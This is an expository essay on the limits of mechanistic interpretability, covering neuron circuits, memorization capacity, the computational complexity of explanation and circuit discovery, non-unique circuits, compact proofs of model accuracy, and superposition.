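Even an accurate name for every neuron would not show which neurons work together to produce a given behaviour. Ordinary neurons are more useful for finding this out than many researchers had expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

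Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a reader can see how each one relates to the fact. But each neuron's contribution to the answer depends on how active it is, which depends on attention and on neurons in earlier layers. A hundred good neuron descriptions don't include those dependencies, which in a dense network could run through any of each neuron's thousands of connections.

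The bracket counter shows how much the connections matter. One coordinate of its residual stream represents how deeply a list is nested, and that label is accurate on short lists. Someone who knew only the label would expect the model to close long lists correctly too. It makes mistakes on them because an attention head averages over the whole text, and the researchers could predict this only because they had traced the weights between nodes.

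## How complete an explanation can be

Tracing the weights between nodes worked for one behaviour of one small model. An explanation of everything a large model does might be too long to read, or take too much computing to find. Many different explanations might fit equally well, and it might be impossible to prove that any of them is accurate.

### Eight billion parameters in words

An explanation that lets someone predict everything a model does must contain the information the model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers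 measured memorization as the number of bits needed to write out the training data, minus the number needed when the trained model's predictions are available.

The amount the models memorized rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

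At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. English prose carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so a written explanation would be about 29 billion characters long. Reading it at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 110 years.

This is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the random-token test had about 20 million parameters. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in its own random-data test. Even 0.8 bits per parameter would mean 24 years of reading. An explanation that reproduced a model's exact probabilities could be longer than any of these figures imply, because the random starting weights leave traces unrelated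 to the training data.

How short the explanation can be depends on what the model has learned. There are 100 million ways to add two numbers below 10,000, but the rule for addition fits in a few lines. No rule shortens a list of birthdays, though. A date within a given century is one of about 36,500, which takes about 15 bits, so a million birthdays take about 15 million bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this limit to estimate the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know.

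One practical response is to explain how a model looks up a birthday and leave the birthdays in a searchable database. This would be a good explanation for most purposes, though complete only together with the database. Nobody knows how much of a language model is like addition and how much is like a list of birthdays. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text fill their capacity by memorizing before they begin to learn general patterns, so a trained model probably contains a good deal of both.

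### What a shorter explanation gets wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the point about length precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity must disagree with the model on at least one input, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same function. The theorem is correct but weak, because the only disagreement could be on an input nobody will ever enter, and no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

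A stronger result applies to functions with no pattern. Suppose a function assigns "yes" or "no" at random to each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁷¹ explanations of at most 170 bits, and each has such a small chance of agreeing with the function on at least three-quarters of the strings that almost certainly none of them does.

Rao mistakenly states this theorem for explanations nearly as long as the full list of 1,024 answers. With about 614 bits, someone can list the answers for 60 percent of the strings, guess the rest, and be right about 80 percent of the time. By standard information theory, recording a long list of patternless yes-or-no facts takes at least 1 bit per fact with no errors, 0.71 bits with a 5 percent error rate, and 0.53 bits with a 10 percent error rate. Tolerating one error in ten would therefore shorten the list by only about half.

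Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The argument relies on dividing the input space into cells and recording one value per cell. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 values and ten inputs need 10 billion. But this growth comes from using a method that ignores the function's structure. A linear function of ten inputs is just as smooth, and eleven numbers describe it completely. Explanations get long when a function lacks a pattern, and a function with many inputs can still have one.

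### Questions that take too long to answer

A short explanation can still be hard to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to answer four questions about a single decision. A loan model, for example, might give 4 points for a steady income, 3 for having no debts, 2 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and approve anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who meets all four conditions would get 10 points.

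1. What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Losing the income and taking on debts leaves 3 points, so the answer is two changes.
2. What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? The income and the lack of debts give 7 points whatever else is true, so the answer is two facts.
3. Does a proposed set of facts guarantee the decision? The income and the savings give 6 points, so they do.
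4. If we know only some of the facts, how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval? If we know only that the applicant has a steady income, it is six out of eight.

In a linear model like this one, anyone can answer the first two questions by ranking the conditions in order of their points. In a neural network the inputs interact, so a condition that makes no difference alone may be decisive when combined with another. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and in the worst case every known method has to search a huge number of them.

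| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed set | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting the approvals | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. For every other entry, no one knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The Σ₂ᵖ entry is harder than NP-complete because there are too many candidate sets to try and even checking one is hard.

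These results support, with qualifications, the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Finding the shortest reason for a decision tree's answer is already NP-complete. Counting is hard for both linear models and networks, but a fast method can approximate the count for linear models and, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks. Finding the smallest change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given some limits on the weights and an unproved assumption from complexity theory.

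### Finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons inside a network. They studied plain MLPs, but transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to any search for circuits of individual neurons in a transformer.

Most of the questions researchers care about are computationally hard. It is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size, say 50 neurons, gives the same output as the whole network on one input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that makes the network behave as it would on a different input. These problems remain hard even when the network has only a few layers, or when the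 circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

Some more modest questions have fast answers:

- To find neurons that are strongly active on all of one set of inputs and on none of another, it is enough to run the network on both sets and look.
- To find out whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of ten chosen neurons, one can try all 1,024 combinations.
- Adolfi and colleagues also give a fast method for finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output on one input and has at least one neuron that it can't do without.

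Quasi-minimal circuits are easier to find because one can be reached by removing neurons from the network one at a time. The full network gives the right output, so if the empty one doesn't, the output must change at some step. The neuron removed at that step is indispensable to the circuit that was left just before it, but that circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular tool for automatic circuit discovery, which also removes one component at a time, mostly finds circuits of this kind. This would explain why its circuits are often larger than necessary and often fail outside the test data.

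The usual reply is that these theorems concern the worst case. An MLP can imitate any logical formula, so the proofs can use networks whose weights encode a difficult puzzle, and training on real data may never produce such a network. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since current methods often give conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. They add that solvers for logical formulas can be applied to the NP-complete problems, and that these solvers work reasonably well in practice on many other hard problems.

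I find the reply more convincing for networks that someone has designed to be easy.

In an additive model, for example, each input's contribution is independent of the others. To find the smallest set of input values that guarantees a decision, one can calculate how much changing each input could lower the score, then fix the inputs with the largest possible drops first. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers additive models in which a small network computes each input's contribution. Sparse weights may help in a similar way, but the pruning method that found OpenAI's small circuits doesn't guarantee that they are the smallest.

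### Several explanations that fit

Unlimited computing power wouldn't necessarily lead to a single explanation. The network below computes exclusive-or with four neurons. It outputs 1 if a − 2b + c + d is above 0.5.

| x, y | a = ReLU(x + y) | b = ReLU(x + y − 1) | c = ReLU(x − y) | d = ReLU(y − x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
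| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete c and d, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the answers stay correct. The same happens if we delete a and b instead. Each pair is a working circuit that would fail if it lost either neuron, and the two pairs have no neurons in common.

The first pair also has two interpretations. Neuron a is active if at least one input is 1, and b is active if both inputs are 1. The final step could mean "a and not b" or "exactly one of a and b". The two rules differ only when b is active without a, which never happens.

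At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, researchers presented a complete count of the alternative explanations for a small network trained on exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched. Several algorithms matched, and a single algorithm could match in more than one place.

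Locatello's theorem and the unrestricted nonlinear maps led to similar ambiguity, but because of missing information about the data or too much freedom in the map. Here the ambiguity arose even though the researchers could see every weight and test every input, and allowed only simple logic gates.

Larger models have the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that different ways of analyzing a language model can produce different circuits for the same behaviour. Researchers often require a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal, but these criteria don't always single out one circuit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that, under one influential definition of these terms, a circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them.

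Having several explanations may not matter if each is good enough for its purpose. Someone can predict the four-neuron network's answers using either circuit, but has to know about both to disable exclusive-or, because deleting a and b leaves the answers unchanged. Judging an explanation by its purpose is reasonable for everyday use, but it makes safety claims harder to support. Even if an auditor finds a harmless circuit that accounts for a model's behaviour, another circuit may produce the same behaviour on the test data and something different elsewhere.

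*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring researchers to specify the interpretation first.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can compare explanations by what each one lets them prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head and no MLP.

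In these models, the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 5, 9, 3, 10, the head gives about 77 percent of its attention to the 10 and 22 percent to the 9. Even when the input is 9, 9, 9, 10, the 10 gets about 53 percent.

Only 64⁴ inputs are possible, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. Their shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, one proof requires checking only simplified inputs, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. A mathematical property of attention guarantees that if the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases to check.

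Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover what a component does, the proof has to use the value that would hurt accuracy most. This is much stricter than setting the component to zero or to its average.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92 | 140 trillion |
| Check simplified inputs | 95.3 | 34 million |
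| Group the simplified inputs as well | 70.2 | 2 million |
| Same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9 | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off, with shorter proofs giving looser guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore measure how good an explanation is, taking into account everything the explanation leaves out.

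The last two rows differ in how they treat components that depend on the same number. Suppose one component adds 10 when that number is odd and subtracts 10 when it is even, while another does the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases gives −20. The better method moves the part they share into one component before taking the worst cases.

### Why small errors add up

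This problem gets worse as a network gets deeper. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Replacing the final product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each table separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too high, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to almost nothing. In practice the errors mostly cancel out, but there may be no short reason why. The only way to prove that they cancel may be to multiply out the tables, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

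*BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for how errors can grow when someone replaces each block of a transformer with an approximation:

total error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

Here ε is the error that a block's replacement introduces, and L is the most that a block can magnify a difference in its input. With 22 blocks and an error of 0.01 each, the total error is at most 0.22 if no block magnifies differences. If each block can double them, the limit on the total is about 42,000, even if the real error is tiny. *BlockCert* applies the formula to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, but has to assume limits on magnification that it can't prove for the whole model, and it doesn't claim a guarantee for all possible inputs.

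Later proofs cover more interesting tasks, such as modular addition, where a more detailed explanation again gave a better bound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle for larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand, and tries to build them from features learned by a sparse dictionary. AI systems that write formal proofs may remove this obstacle, but they can't find a short reason why the errors cancel if none exists.

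Other researchers study larger networks but prove less about them. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a finding about attention on one input, such as which tokens get the most weight, and certify that it holds for all small changes to that input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for provable guarantees in automatic circuit discovery. A guarantee about one input and its neighbours is useful, but it doesn't cover a prompt on another subject.

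### How overlap saves neurons

Interference between overlapping features is a natural source of small errors. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how much a network gains from this overlap. In their main problem, a layer receives features and has to compute new ones. Each new feature is present only if two particular input features are both present. For example, "French recipe" could require both "in French" and "about cooking". Only a few features are present at a time.

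Suppose a layer computes 1,000 new features, each from a pair of its 1,000 input features. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so it takes about 19 bits to specify the pair for one new feature and about 18,900 bits for all of them. The weights have to store this information. At 3.6 bits per weight, that requires at least about 5,300 weights, which would fit in a square weight matrix 73 neurons wide. A layer with one neuron per feature would need 1,000 neurons.

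Adler and Shavit prove that computing m features generally takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, and they construct a network that comes close to this limit. A layer with n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, or roughly 1.4 million for 4,096 neurons, ignoring a constant factor. This is far below the number of features a layer can store, which can grow exponentially with n. An earlier construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) computes only about n^1.5 features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this with the nearly quadratic number that Adler and Shavit reach by cleaning up the signals after every stage.

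Whether training finds such solutions depends on details such as the loss function. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained toy networks with fewer than 100 neurons on 100 features. With the usual squared error, the networks learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, they learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons, because the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. One error of 1 adds less to the loss than two errors of 0.8 when errors are squared (1 against 1.28), but more when they are raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.82).

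*The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that having fewer neurons than features is not enough to show that a layer computes in superposition, because several mechanisms could produce the same count. Average error can also mislead, since a layer with an average error below 10⁻²¹ can still get at least one feature wrong on most inputs if it computes enough features.

The bounds also help explain why readable networks are inefficient. In the example with 1,000 new features, a network without overlap has one neuron per feature, each with just two nonzero weights. Recording which inputs those weights connect to again takes about 18,900 bits. The network with overlap holds the same amount of information in 73 neurons, so the readable one has no more to explain. But the readable one is about 14 times as wide, and nearly all of its weights are zeros, which current chips handle badly.
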